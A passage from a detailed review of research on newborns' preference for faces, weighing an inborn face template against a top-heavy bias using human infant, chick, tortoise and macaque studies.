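| Upright face | top left, top right, bottom middle | 3 | 1 |
| Inverted face | top middle, bottom left, bottom right | −3 | −1 |
| Full top row | top left, top middle, top right | 1 | 3 |
| Lopsided non-face | top left, top middle, bottom left | −1 | 1 |

Both rules score the upright face higher than the inverted one, so an experiment that compares only these two patterns cannot show which account is right, however many newborns take part. Most of the early evidence for Conspec has this limitation. The full top row can distinguish the accounts, because it scores lower than the face on the template but higher on the top-heavy rule. The lopsided pattern can too, because it ties with the face on the top-heavy rule but scores 4 points lower on the template.

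Kleiner's 69% result has the same weakness. Turati and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with noticing that her schematic face was strongly top-heavy, while the hybrid it beat was almost symmetrical.

Nobody is sure why newborns prefer top-heavy patterns. Simion and her colleagues suggest that newborns see better in the upper part of the visual field, perhaps because the superior colliculus is especially involved in looking upward. Turati and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that the lower part of the field is more sensitive. A top-heavy pattern would then look more balanced, and newborns might prefer balance.

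A different explanation comes from a computer model of newborns' limited two-eyed vision, tested on a robot with two cameras. The model favours parts of a scene where the two images agree. With both cameras, it produced a preference for faces similar to newborns'. It also predicts newborns' preference for horizontal over vertical stripes, which has nothing to do with faces. Simion and Di Giorgio find the model promising but say it needs more testing.

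### Faces against top-heavy patterns

Turati and colleagues ran the kind of comparison the grid requires. They showed newborns one to four days old pairs of white head shapes, each containing three black squares. The first experiment paired two non-face arrangements, one with two squares at the top and the other with two at the bottom. The second paired a face-like arrangement with a non-face that also had two squares at the top. In the third, one head had a face-like arrangement squeezed into its lower half, and the other had an inverted arrangement in its upper half.

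The table compares these results with two from the 1996 experiments. The shares come from the average number of seconds newborns looked at each pattern.

| Comparison | Source | Newborns | Template predicts | Top-heavy rule predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright face or inverted face | Umilta and colleagues | 20 | upright | upright | 63% upright |
| Plain upright face or striped inverted face | Umilta and colleagues | 15 | upright | upright | 62% upright |
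| Top-heavy or bottom-heavy non-face | Turati and colleagues | 16 | no preference | top-heavy | 59% top-heavy |
| Face or top-heavy non-face | Turati and colleagues | 15 | face | no preference | 54% face (not reliable) |
| Low face or high inverted face | Turati and colleagues | 15 | face | inverted face | 66% inverted face |

The top-heavy rule, that newborns prefer patterns with more features at the top, better explains why they turn toward face-like patterns. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion later obtained similar results with photographs. Simion and Di Giorgio report that newborns preferred a scrambled face with more features at the top to a real face.

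However, the most direct test of whether the face-like arrangement adds anything compared a face with a top-heavy non-face in only 15 babies. They slightly favored the face, and 11 of the 15 looked at it more often. With so few babies, the test could easily have missed a modest preference for faces.

How to interpret the result with the low face depends on what a template specifies. If it specifies only the blobs' positions relative to one another, newborns should have preferred the low face, but if it specifies where eyes and a mouth belong within a head, a face crowded into the chin fits it badly too.

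Turati and colleagues offered three interpretations of their results. Conspec might exist but be so loosely defined that many top-heavy patterns trigger it. It might exist alongside separate general biases that can overpower it. Or there might be no Conspec, only the general biases. They favoured the last interpretation because newborns also prefer top-heavy arrangements of five squares that look nothing like a face. They suggested testing whether the preferences for faces and for top-heavy patterns both fade at six weeks, in which case a single mechanism would probably explain both. *Face Processing in Early Development* cites studies that found no consistent top-heavy bias at three months. This is consistent with a single mechanism, but three months is too late to show whether the two preferences fade together.

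When Teresa Farroni and colleagues reversed the contrast of the patterns, newborns no longer preferred an upright face to an inverted one. They argued that if only the number of elements at the top mattered, reversing the contrast should have made no difference. Faces are usually lit from above, which makes the eyes look dark, so Farroni's group concluded that natural selection had tuned newborns to faces in natural light.

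Simion and Di Giorgio reply that a missing preference is weak evidence. Reversing the contrast changes the phase of every component of the image, and it may make the elements harder to pick out, because people tend to see dark regions as objects and light ones as background. In the grid, both rules count dark cells, so with the colours reversed each would predict a preference for the inverted face, which the newborns did not show either. The lack of preference that Farroni's group found would fit a template that responded only to a good match, but it would also fit any mechanism that works poorly with light elements on a dark background.

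Researchers also disagree about how detailed an inborn description of a face would be. Slater (2002), in *Visual perception in the newborn infant*, argues that it must be much richer than three dots, partly because newborns look longer at attractive faces. Simion and Di Giorgio describe experiments that suggest otherwise, in which newborns showed no preference between a human and a monkey face matched for contrast and fineness of detail, or between monkey faces with and without human eyes. A preference for human faces appeared by three months. A rough template would explain the newborns' lack of preference as well as top-heaviness does, since Morton and Johnson never required Conspec to distinguish species.

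### The size of the preference, in girls and boys

Most of these experiments tested fewer than 25 babies, and the size of the preference varies with what else the babies can look at. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, 13 newborns spent 78% of their looking time on a face and the rest on an image of visual noise. Effects found in small samples also tend to be exaggerated, because researchers are more likely to notice and publish large ones.

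Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger sample in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*. In Cambridge, 130 newborns, on average 33 hours old, were shown a silent 70-second video with a woman's moving face on one side and a Newton's cradle (a row of swinging balls) on the other. They spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face. The preference was reliable but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26).

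In a video study by Khan's team, girls gave the face 58.5% of their looking time and boys 51.2%, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The boys showed no clear preference. The result partly supports Connellan and colleagues, who tested 102 newborns with a live face and a mobile made from scrambled facial features. Critics had objected that the experimenter, whose own face was the stimulus, might have influenced the babies if she had guessed their sex. Khan's team used a video to avoid this problem, and their gaze coders did not know the babies' sex or which side the face was on.

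Other evidence makes a general sex difference doubtful. Khan and colleagues describe a recent meta-analysis of 20 experiments on infants in their first month, which found no significant difference but had little power to detect a small one. They point out that many of those experiments showed a single face or compared faces with one another rather than with objects. In their own study, girls and boys did not differ reliably in how many seconds they looked at the face or at the object, but they did differ in how they divided their time between the two.

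It is also unclear what the girls preferred. Khan's team deliberately made the face and the balls look different, so the girls may have been responding to top-heaviness, colour or the way the face moved. They may also have been slightly more mature at birth, or quicker to tire of the repetitive balls. The team thinks prenatal hormones may contribute, but did not measure any. The average is more useful for the wider question than the sex difference, because it shows that these newborns spent nearly half of their looking time on the balls even when the alternative was a smiling, moving face.

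### Subcortical and cortical routes

Umilta and colleagues looked for signs that newborns' preference for face-like patterns depends on the subcortical route, where Morton and Johnson placed Conspec. Each superior colliculus gets most of its input from the eye on the opposite side, which makes the route more sensitive to things on the outer (temporal) side of each eye's view than on the inner (nasal) side. They covered one eye of each of 15 newborns and showed upright and inverted face patterns one at a time. On the outer side, the newborns turned toward the upright face an average of 2.13 times, compared with 1.47 times for the inverted one. On the inner side, the averages were 1.80 for the upright face and 1.73 for the inverted one.

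The difference suggests that the superior colliculus is involved, if such an asymmetry is a sign of the subcortical route. But it does not favour a face detector over a top-heavy bias, because Simion and Di Giorgio trace that bias to the superior colliculus as well. The two sides largely agree on the mechanism's location but disagree about its function.

Recordings from single neurons in monkeys provide more direct evidence on that. According to Kobylkov and Vallortigara, the fast-responding neurons in the pulvinar that treat upright and inverted patterns alike responded more strongly to faces and face-like drawings than to simple geometric shapes, and those in the superior colliculus responded more strongly to face-like patterns than to scrambled ones.

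These neurons respond the same way to upright and inverted patterns, so they cannot explain the newborn's preference on their own. On the grid, they would give the same score to two patterns that the template rule scores at 3 and −3. They might detect a cluster of dark blobs in a lighter surround, with greater sensitivity in the upper visual field making the upright version more effective. Such a subcortical mechanism would help newborns find faces without being a face template. The detector may also lie elsewhere. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest the amygdala, which contains neurons tuned to facial features in adult humans and monkeys. A subcortical detector remains possible, but the recordings in the pulvinar and superior colliculus remove what would have been the best direct evidence for one.

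The cortex may also contribute from birth. Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, recorded EEG from babies one to four days old. They presented each pattern at a steady rhythm and measured how strongly brain activity followed that rhythm. This technique, called frequency tagging, gets a usable signal from a short recording. Upright face-like patterns produced a stronger response than inverted ones across many electrodes. The estimated sources of this response lay partly in regions that process faces in adults, somewhat more on the right side. Buiatti and colleagues concluded that a cortical route specialised for faces already works at birth.

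The data don't require that conclusion. Kobylkov and Vallortigara, who support an innate detector, warn that the cortical activity may only be relaying signals from subcortical regions. Babies a few days old have also had time to see faces. A difference in response to upright and inverted patterns could again come from top-heaviness.

However, Kobylkov and Vallortigara report that the EEG experiment found no general response to top-heavy patterns, and that the response depended on whether the elements were symmetrical about the vertical midline. This is probably the best evidence from human newborns that they respond to something more specific than top-heaviness. It is difficult to reconcile with the looking-time experiments, in which lopsided top-heavy patterns did as well as faces. The EEG may pick up cortical processing that does not yet control where a newborn looks, much as Morton and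 Johnson supposed for Conlern. In that case both sets of results could be right, but the early cortical response would not explain why newborns turn their heads. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also cite recordings from newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face, which avoid the problem of early experience.

### Fetuses and face-like lights

All the babies in the top-heavy experiments had already spent at least a day among faces. Turati and colleagues acknowledge that this experience might have caused the preference for top-heavy patterns. Testing before birth would rule out that possibility. Reid and colleagues reported such a test in 2017, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite the result as evidence that the bias toward faces exists in the womb.

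Reid's team projected three dots of light through the mother's abdomen and used ultrasound to watch 39 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy. The fetuses turned their heads toward the dots more often when the dots formed an upright, face-like triangle than when they formed an inverted one. The following year, Scheel and colleagues published a critique that identified serious problems with the method and the analysis. One difficulty is that skin, muscle and the wall of the uterus scatter light, so the three dots may merge into a single glow before they reach the fetus, and an upright triangle would then look much like an inverted one.

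The fetal result is therefore too uncertain to be strong evidence. A convincing replication would show that the bias needs no experience of faces, which the experiments on babies a few days old cannot show. But a triangle of dots and its inverted version differ in top-heaviness as well as in how much they resemble a face, so the replication would also need a top-heavy pattern that doesn't resemble a face to show which difference the fetus was responding to.

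## How quickly infants learn faces

Most of the babies in the experiments on face-like patterns were at least a day old. By that age a newborn can tell its mother from a stranger by sight, so it may have learned something about faces in general too. How far this weakens the case for an inborn detector depends on what newborns learn and how much they need to see to learn it.

### The mother's face

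*Neonatal recognition of the mother's face* (Bushnell, Sai and Mullin, 1989) reported that newborns look longer at their mother than at a stranger. The mothers kept quiet, and the experimenters sprayed a strong air freshener before each trial so that the babies could not identify their mothers by smell. An experimenter held the baby, though, and babies may associate being held with their mother's face. *Responses to mother's face in 3-week to 5-month-old infants* (Bartrip, Morton and de Schonen, 2001) describes a stricter test that Olivier Pascalis and colleagues published in 1995. Four-day-olds sat in a chair with no adult touching them, and they still looked longer at their mothers.

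Newborns seem to learn their mother's face after very little exposure. Bushnell (2001), in *Mother's face recognition in newborn infants*, reached this conclusion by comparing how much opportunity babies had had to see their mother with how strongly they preferred her. In a related experiment that Slater describes, babies with a mean age of 2 days 16 hours remembered their mother's face after a 15-minute delay. If the head-camera estimates hold for the first days of life, a baby of that age has had faces in view for about six hours in total.

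The mother's voice appears to help newborns learn her face. Sai, who also worked on the 1989 experiments, reported four more in *The role of the mother's voice in developing mother's face preference* (2005). Newborns who had seen and heard their mother until 5 to 15 minutes before the test strongly preferred her face, even though she was silent during the test. Newborns who had not heard their mother's voice since birth showed no preference. Sai concluded that babies learn the voice in the womb and then use it to learn the face.

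That conclusion is weaker because, in one of the experiments without the voice, the babies seldom turned their heads toward either woman, and a baby that hardly looks cannot show a preference. Not hearing a familiar voice might have left them less alert. It might also have given them less reason to look at their mothers in the hours before the test, in which case the voice helped simply by drawing their eyes to the face.

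Slater describes other experiments that make Sai's explanation more plausible. Two-day-olds learned which sound went with which picture if the sound played only while they looked at the picture, but not if it played continuously. In another experiment, newborns learned to pair a toy with a sound only when both came from the same place. A talking mother's voice comes from where her face is, so newborns could learn to associate the two without any mechanism specific to faces.

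### Single faces and averages

Newborns can learn a stranger's face too. According to *How a Hat May Affect 3-Month-Olds' Recognition of a Face*, newborns who have grown used to a photograph of a stranger prefer a new face, even after a two-minute break. With their mother, they prefer the familiar face. Infants often look longer at something familiar while they are still learning it, and at something new once they know it well, so researchers cannot always predict which face an infant will prefer.

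In 1993 Walton and Bower reported, in *Newborns Form "Prototypes" in Less Than 1 Minute*, that newborns can learn some of what faces have in common, which is a greater achievement than remembering a face. The babies controlled what they saw by sucking. After seeing several faces, they preferred a computer-made blend of those faces to a blend of faces they had not seen. The effect appeared on the first look at each blend and faded over the rest of the experiment.

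de Haan, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in *Recognition of individual faces and average face prototypes*, point out that Walton and Bower did not check whether the newborns could tell the original faces apart. If they could not, the blend may have looked familiar only because it resembled everything they had just seen.

De Haan and colleagues showed infants four women's faces, one at a time, and then tested them with two pairs of pictures. One pair was a new face and one of the four, and the other was one of the four and an average of all four. An infant who had mentally averaged the faces should find the average most familiar, and so look longer at the individual face.

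| | One month (12 infants) | Three months (12 infants) |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for each face | 80 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Looking at the new face rather than a familiar one | 77% | 62% |
| Looking at a familiar face rather than the average | 53% | 76% |

One-month-olds and three-month-olds both remembered individual faces, but only the three-month-olds treated the average face as familiar. The one-month-olds still did not when the researchers made the test easier. The groups were small, but the difference on the average face was large. Ten of the twelve three-month-olds looked longer at the individual face than at the average one, compared with four of the one-month-olds.

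The experiment tested a revised version of Morton and Johnson's theory. In the original version, infants could not recognise individuals until six to eight weeks, but earlier experiments had shown that newborns recognise their mothers. Johnson and de Haan therefore proposed that an early form of memory based on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores faces one by one from birth, and that the cortex relates them to one another only after six to eight weeks. Simion and Di Giorgio add that newborns seem to process faces with the same operations they use for any other visual object. On either view, a baby can recognise its mother's face without knowing much about faces in general.

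### Hairline, eyes and mouth

In the second part of the 1995 experiment, mother and stranger both wore headscarves, and the four-day-olds showed no preference. Pascalis and colleagues concluded that newborns learn the outer parts of the face, which fits newborns' limited eyesight. The edge of the hair is large and often high in contrast, whereas much of the detail around the eyes and mouth is too fine or faint for them to see.

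Bartrip and colleagues followed this up with 77 infants between 19 and 155 days old. The mother and a stranger put their heads through two holes in a black screen and looked at the infant without expression for 20 seconds, then swapped places. They did this with their faces uncovered, with headscarves, and with white masks that hid everything except the hair, ears and jawline. Infants first showed a reliable preference for their mothers at 35 to 40 days when the women wore headscarves, but only at 115 to 125 days when they wore masks.

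The mask result does not fit a simple order of "outline first, features later". If newborns recognised their mothers by the hairline alone, older infants should have recognised them easily when only the hairline was visible. The masks also upset the infants more than anything else in the experiment, which may have hidden an ability they had. Alternatively, newborns may learn the head as a whole, so that covering any large part of it prevents recognition.

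Slater, Bremner and colleagues (2000), in *Newborn Infants' Preference for Attractive Faces*, favour that explanation. They had already found that newborns look longer at faces adults call attractive, and wanted to know which part of the face was responsible. They edited pairs of photographs so that the two faces had either the same hair and outline or the same eyes, nose and mouth. The more attractive face received 57.1% of looking time from 16 newborns when only the inner features differed, and 50.8% from 13 newborns when only the outer features differed. The babies were 57 hours old on average, so newborns can respond to inner features well before five weeks, even if they cannot yet use them to recognise their mothers.

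The ages from Bartrip's experiment are approximate. The team tested whether looking differed from chance in six age groups under three conditions, without correcting for the 18 tests. About one of those tests should come out positive by luck, and only three did. The strangers also looked less like the mothers than they might have, which made the task easier. *Infant visual preference for the mother's face and longitudinal associations with emotional reactivity* cites an experiment in which even six-month-olds showed no sign of recognising their mothers beside a stranger who looked similar.

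### Familiar groups and species

By three months, experience also affects which kinds of faces infants prefer. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing in the First Year of Life* reports that three-month-olds, unlike newborns, look longer at faces of their own ethnic group than at others. Infants who grow up mostly among people of another group do not show this preference, which is good evidence that exposure produces it.

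Infants tend to prefer faces of the same gender as their main caregiver, but *Asian infants show preference for own-race but not other-race female faces* found this preference only within the familiar ethnic group. Eleven three-month-olds spent 65% of their looking time on Asian women's faces when these were paired with Asian men's. Across all the infants, aged three to nine months, the figure was 57% for Asian women and 46% for women of another group. The infants had apparently learned what the women around them looked like rather than a general difference between women and men.

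The own-ethnicity preference does not appear in every experiment. In *Modeling Infant i's Look on Trial t*, the same infants had no reliable preference at three months but preferred faces of the other ethnic group at six and nine months. The older infants may have been so familiar with faces of their own group that the others interested them more. At three months, the direction of the preference depended on the infant's style of looking, which could explain why results from small samples differ.

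Infants' ability to tell individuals apart also changes through perceptual narrowing, in which they become less sensitive to differences they rarely encounter. *The Other-Race-Effect on Audiovisual Speech Integration in Infants* notes that six-month-olds can tell individual monkeys apart, as well as individual people, but nine-month-olds can do this only with people. Human faces show a similar pattern. According to *Perceptual Narrowing in Speech and Face Recognition*, white infants could tell individuals apart in four ethnic groups at three months, in two at six months, and only in their own at nine months.

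If young infants can tell monkeys apart without having met any, recognition does not begin with a template of the human face. Experience seems to narrow an ability that starts out broad. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes one proposed mechanism, in which infants learn to attend to the features that distinguish the individuals they meet. As support, it cites experiments in which researchers trained infants with picture books of individually named monkeys.

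Chien, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Developing the Own-Race Advantage in 4-, 6-, and 9-Month-Old Taiwanese Infants*, propose that infants get better at recognizing familiar kinds of faces rather than worse at recognizing unfamiliar ones. They showed infants faces cropped to an oval, without hair. Four-month-olds noticed a change of person only when the faces were Taiwanese, so they had no early ability to distinguish faces from other groups that they could later lose. *The development of the own-race advantage in school-age children* notes that experiments with cropped faces tend to find an own-group advantage at three or four months, while those with full faces find it later. Perhaps younger infants in the full-face experiments were telling people apart by their hair. *Is Visual Perceptual Narrowing an Obligatory Developmental Process?* adds that recent findings cast doubt on how general perceptual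 narrowing is, so the ages in the standard account may depend as much on the tests as on the infants.

### Infants who grew up among masks

The COVID-19 pandemic changed infants' exposure to faces on a scale no experiment could have. In Japan, more than 90% of people wore masks in public, and many continued for about three years. Babies born in that period saw bare faces at home but mostly masked faces elsewhere.

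Kobayashi, Sugai and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in face experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic*, showed infants photographs of their mother and another woman, both masked or both unmasked. They tested one group in Tokyo, where restrictions were tighter, and another in two provincial cities. Shirai, Kawai and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Visual Preference for Upright Faces During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Japan*, sent tablets to families' homes and compared how long infants looked at upright and upside-down computer-generated faces. Their experiment concerns face detection, while Kobayashi's concerns recognition. The table gives the average share of looking time spent on the mother's face or the upright face, with chance at 50%.

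| Experiment | Age | Infants | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother or stranger, Tokyo (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 5–8 months | 22 | 58.3% | 50.5% |
| Mother or stranger, provincial cities (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 5–8 months | 21 | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Upright or inverted (Shirai and colleagues) | 4–5 months | 32 | 65% | 57% |
| Upright or inverted (Shirai and colleagues) | 7–8 months | 32 | 56% | 55% |

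The 50.5% for unmasked mothers in Tokyo is surprising because these infants had seen their mothers' bare faces every day, and infants in earlier experiments had preferred their mothers' faces. The Tokyo infants probably did recognise their mothers, because their individual scores were widely spread instead of clustering around 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that some infants had seen so few other bare faces that their mother's had become too familiar, and a stranger's was more interesting.

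A later survey of 22 of the families gives this idea some support but cannot settle it. The 16 infants who preferred their mothers had seen an average of 29 unmasked people, and the six who preferred the stranger had seen 5.5. Infants in Tokyo and the provinces had seen about the same number on average (21 and 23), which seems to count against exposure as the reason for the regional difference. But only six Tokyo families replied, and one infant who had seen 84 people raised their average. Four of the other five had seen six or fewer, whereas a typical provincial infant had seen 17 or 18. The Tokyo parents were also recalling events from more than a year earlier.

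Infants in the study by Shirai and colleagues preferred upright faces more strongly when the faces were masked. Familiarity with masks could explain this, but the study had no comparison group from before the pandemic. Shirai and colleagues also expected older infants, who go out more, to prefer upright masked faces more strongly, but the older infants' preference was weaker. A mask leaves features visible only in the top half of the face, so a remaining top-heavy bias might produce the same result, although that bias seems to fade by three months. They also cite a different experiment by Galusca and colleagues, in which infants of three and six months had no preference between upright and inverted masked faces, and older infants preferred the inverted ones.

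These preferences may not all reflect one underlying interest in faces. In *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures*, Viktorsson and Astor (2026) measured how long 50 ten-month-olds looked at a face among objects, how often they followed another person's gaze, and whether they looked more at a speaker's eyes or mouth. As a group, the infants gave the face 53% of their looking time, where chance was 25%, and they followed gaze reliably. But individual infants' scores on the three measures were barely correlated, at 0.04 between face preference and gaze following, −0.10 between face preference and looking at the eyes, and −0.20 between gaze following and looking at the eyes.

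The sample was too small to detect weak links, and ten-month-olds may differ from newborns. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a preference for the mother, a preference for upright faces and the tracking of a moving pattern all measure the same thing. An experience that changes one may not change the others.

### What speed shows about priors

Slater counts early learning among the evidence that babies are born with a representation of the face. He sides with Martha Farah and colleagues, who argued in 2000 that the distinction between faces and other objects is "fully determined prior to any postnatal experience", against Charles Nelson's 2001 conclusion that infants learn to recognise faces. However, both could be right, because Nelson's claim is about recognition and Farah's is about detection.

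Fast learning does require a favourable starting point, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a learner is considering some description of what faces look like, and each glimpse of a face multiplies the odds in favour of that description by the same factor r. After n glimpses,

odds after = odds before × rⁿ

Quick learning can come from a strong prior or from very informative experience, and speed alone is not enough to tell which. If a learner starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each glimpse doubles them, it needs ten glimpses to reach even odds. It needs only four if it starts at 1 to 10, and only three if it starts at 1 to 1,000 but each glimpse multiplies the odds by ten.

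A newborn's experience of faces is unusually informative. Newborns see only a few faces, mostly from the front, close up and for long periods, and a voice they already know may help them single out one of these faces. The prior that speeds up learning can also be general rather than specific to faces. For example, a tendency to connect sights and sounds that come from the same place would help babies learn about rattles as well as faces. How quickly babies learn their mother's face is therefore evidence against a blank learner, which hardly anyone defends, but only weak evidence for a face template.

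The speed of learning matters more when it limits what a baby could have learned before a test, and by two days of age it rules out little. For example, newborns prefer attractive faces, and adults tend to find averaged faces attractive. Newborns might prefer such faces because they resemble an inborn template, or because they resemble an average of the faces seen since birth. If de Haan and colleagues are right that one-month-olds do not form averages, the second explanation fails, but some other visual property of attractive faces could still be responsible.

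The limit is much tighter for the babies that Goren, Sarty and Wu tested, who were nine minutes old, though nine minutes may be long enough to learn a face. A baby that age might well have looked at someone for a minute. In a pilot test by de Haan and colleagues, all 13 one-month-olds preferred a new face after looking at another for a total of 52 seconds. Walton and colleagues claimed in 1998 that newborns can learn to identify a face in eight-tenths of a second.

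In the pilot test, infants only had to remember one still photograph, shown repeatedly. To follow a schematic face because of learning, a newborn would have to generalise from that minute of seeing a few moving, partly masked people to a flat drawing. De Haan's one-month-olds could not even recognise the average of four photographs after up to 80 seconds with each. Walton and Bower's study is the main evidence that newborns can generalise from faces at all, and it has the gap de Haan and colleagues identified. Rapid learning is therefore a reasonable explanation for many preferences at two days, but a poor one for a preference in the first minutes after birth.

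## Chicks and monkeys raised without seeing faces

Nobody can keep a human baby from seeing faces, so a newborn's preference for them could always come from fast learning. Researchers can rule this out in animals by hatching chicks in the dark and keeping them alone, or by raising monkeys for months with keepers who wear masks. The results seem at first to conflict. Chicks approach faces without ever having seen one, while monkeys raised without faces show little interest in them.

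### Chicks in the dark

Chicks walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so an experimenter can test them before they have had any company. A chick only has to stay in the dark until it hatches and then live alone for a day or two. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, ethical and practical limits rule out such complete control with baby primates, and raising rodents in darkness disrupts the development of their visual cortex.

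*The Evolution of Social Orienting* reviews the early work, much of which offered chicks a choice between a stuffed jungle fowl and a red box. Chicks preferred the fowl, and in 1988 Johnson and Horn tried to find out why. Chicks preferred an intact fowl to a box covered with cut-up pieces of its pelt, but not to a fowl with its parts reassembled in the wrong places, as long as the head was visible. The head alone attracted chicks as much as the whole bird did. So did a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, a predator, which suggests that the preference is not specific to the chicks' own species.

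The preference for the fowl also depends on experience, though not experience of faces. In one set of experiments, it emerged two to five hours after chicks had run about, been handled or heard a hen's calls. None of these experiences could teach a chick what a head looks like. They only allow the preference to appear, so it is still innate in the sense Morton and Johnson intended.

Orsola Rosa Salva and her colleagues tested chicks with a photograph of a woman's face and an image of visual noise, a pair they also showed to human newborns. The noise had the same colours and mixture of fine and coarse detail as the face. Forty chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in lit cages lined with white paper. To keep the chicks from seeing faces, the researchers made sure that the drinking water gave no reflection, carried the chicks in closed boxes, and covered their heads or eyes before handling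 them. On its second day, each chick spent six minutes in a runway 45 cm long with the face at one end and the noise at the other. Twenty-nine chicks went to the face first and 11 to the noise. On average, the chicks spent 71% of their choosing time near the face.

Noise is a weak comparison, because a chick might prefer any coherent object to a jumble. Rosa Salva, Regolin and Vallortigara published more informative experiments in 2010, using schematic patterns. Chicks preferred the face-like pattern however many elements the other pattern had in its upper half. They preferred it even to three blobs in a row near the top of the head, which is equally top-heavy. The same comparison in human newborns, with only 15 babies, gave no reliable answer. Chicks therefore provide the evidence against a simple top-heavy bias that is missing for humans. However, they see much more sharply than newborn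 babies and might use details that a baby cannot.

### Neurons that respond to a face-like pattern

Until recently, nobody had found a neural basis for the chicks' preference. In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) recorded from 540 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium of six chicks that had never seen a face. This area of the bird forebrain is involved in attention, decisions and categorising objects.

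The chicks hatched in dark incubators and lived alone in cages with non-reflective walls. Everyone who fed or handled them wore a black mask that covered the whole face. Between the third and sixth days, the chicks learned to watch a screen on which an empty head outline appeared, often followed by a mealworm. The researchers implanted electrodes on the seventh day and recorded between the eighth and the twelfth. Each test pattern appeared inside the familiar outline for half a second, and mealworms came equally often after each pattern, so neither the outline nor the food can explain why a neuron would respond to one pattern more than another.

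Seven patterns served to identify face-selective neurons: an upright face-like triangle of dots, the same triangle inverted, three dots in a line, the two eyes alone, each eye alone and the beak alone. A neuron qualified if its response to the upright face differed reliably from its response to every other pattern for at least a tenth of a second. Forty-three neurons (8%) passed, and the share was similar in every chick, at 6 to 10%. To measure how strongly each neuron favoured the face, Kobylkov and colleagues used a standard index,

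FSI = (R_face − R_other) / (R_face + R_other)

where R_face is the neuron's average firing rate for the upright face and R_other its average for the rest. A neuron that fires twice as fast for the face scores 0.33. Thirty-two of the 43 neurons differed by at least that much in one direction or the other. Four of the 43 were inhibited, firing less for the face than for other patterns.

The researchers shuffled the labels on the trials and estimated that about 20 neurons would pass their test by chance, so nearly half of the 43 that preferred the face may be false positives. Other neurons preferred the lone beak (39), the inverted face (33) or the row of dots (33), and the difference between 43 and 33 could easily be due to chance. The neuron count alone is therefore weak evidence for a face detector.

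Other parts of the analysis are stronger. A computer program that used the responses of all the recorded neurons, not just the selected ones, identified the upright face among 11 patterns on 24% of trials, compared with 9% expected by chance. Without the face-selective neurons, the program could not tell the upright face from the inverted one. Kobylkov and colleagues also showed the chicks "Picasso-like" faces, with both eyes shifted to one side, which had not been used to select the neurons. The face-selective neurons that fired more for the face responded less to these than to the symmetrical face. This is weak evidence on its own, because neurons chosen for a high response to one pattern will usually respond less to any new one. But a program trained to separate faces from non-faces mistook the Picasso-like patterns for faces 24% of the time, three times as often as it mistook ordinary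 non-faces. That should not happen if the neurons had been selected by luck.

The effect seems real, and a general preference for certain visual properties does not explain it well. The upright face, the inverted face and the row of dots are nearly identical in brightness and fineness of detail, and the row is as top-heavy as the face. The chicks' neurons were sensitive to how the dots were arranged.

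The neurons' role is less clear. About a third of them were most selective after the pattern had disappeared, which suggests that they are involved in attention or decisions rather than in first detecting a face. The program could identify the face from activity recorded only 30 milliseconds after it appeared, so detection may happen earlier, in the subcortical structures that send signals to this part of the forebrain. But the researchers had smoothed the recordings over about 100 milliseconds, which makes the 30-millisecond figure unreliable. They also didn't test the neurons with photographs of faces or ordinary objects, so nobody knows whether the neurons would respond to a hen.

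The chick result weakens the argument that a detector for three elements in a particular arrangement is too complicated to develop without experience of faces, because at least one vertebrate seems to develop one. It cannot show that monkeys or people are born with face areas, because birds have no direct counterpart of those areas.

### Tortoise hatchlings

The usual explanation for why evolution would give chicks and babies a bias toward faces is that they need to find a parent. Tortoises of the genus *Testudo*, however, have had no parental care for at least 30 million years, and their hatchlings ignore or avoid one another. Versace, Damini and Stancher (2020), in *Early preference for face-like stimuli in solitary species*, tested 136 hatchlings that had never seen a face. They placed each hatchling between two patterns and recorded which pattern it approached first.

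Sixteen of 23 hatchlings chose a face-like pattern over an inverted one, and 20 of 27 chose it over an asymmetric one. Only 14 of 25 chose it over a top-heavy column of three blobs. In other tests, hatchlings tended to prefer two blobs arranged vertically to two arranged horizontally, and blobs that fitted the outline to blobs that did not. Versace and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a preference in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, only the preference over the asymmetric pattern would be statistically reliable.

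The tortoises' results look more like the general biases that Simion and Turati proposed for babies than like the chicks' more specific preference. Versace and colleagues suggest that such a bias goes back to a common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals more than 300 million years ago, and that it may help young animals attend to living things, which can lead them to food or other resources. They also accept that it may have no function. If tortoises share the bias, an inborn attraction to face-like patterns need not have evolved for social life, and finding one in a newborn baby would not by itself show that the baby is prepared to learn about people.

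### The normal timetable in macaques

Monkeys are much more closely related to humans than chicks are, and researchers can follow their face patches as they develop. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone's group repeatedly scanned four macaques, two of them from 10 days to more than two years of age. The monkeys lived with their mothers for the first four to six months and saw many faces.

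When researchers scanned four monkeys using still pictures of faces and objects, the adult pattern of face patches was clear by 153 days of age in one monkey, 199 and 207 days in two others, and 277 days in the fourth, which they had scanned less often. Once the patches appeared, they stayed in the same places, and even small differences between the two sides of one monkey's brain persisted.

The regions that would become face patches showed some organisation before that. At about one month, they already responded more to films of faces than to films of scenes. But they responded about as strongly when the researchers replaced the faces in the same films with coarse blocks of colour, so the early response was not specific to faces. At around 73 to 102 days, they responded equally strongly to still pictures of faces and objects.

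The future face patches then became selective for faces more because their response to objects declined than because their response to faces grew. Livingstone's group took this as a sign of pruning, the loss of connections that the brain does not use.

A scan averages over many neurons, however, so a monkey without a visible face patch may still have face-selective neurons. Rodman and colleagues had already found such neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys as young as 39 days, though the neurons fired more weakly than in adults. Those monkeys could have learned about faces by that age, but the finding still shows that scans miss some of the early development.

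### Monkeys raised by people in welders' masks

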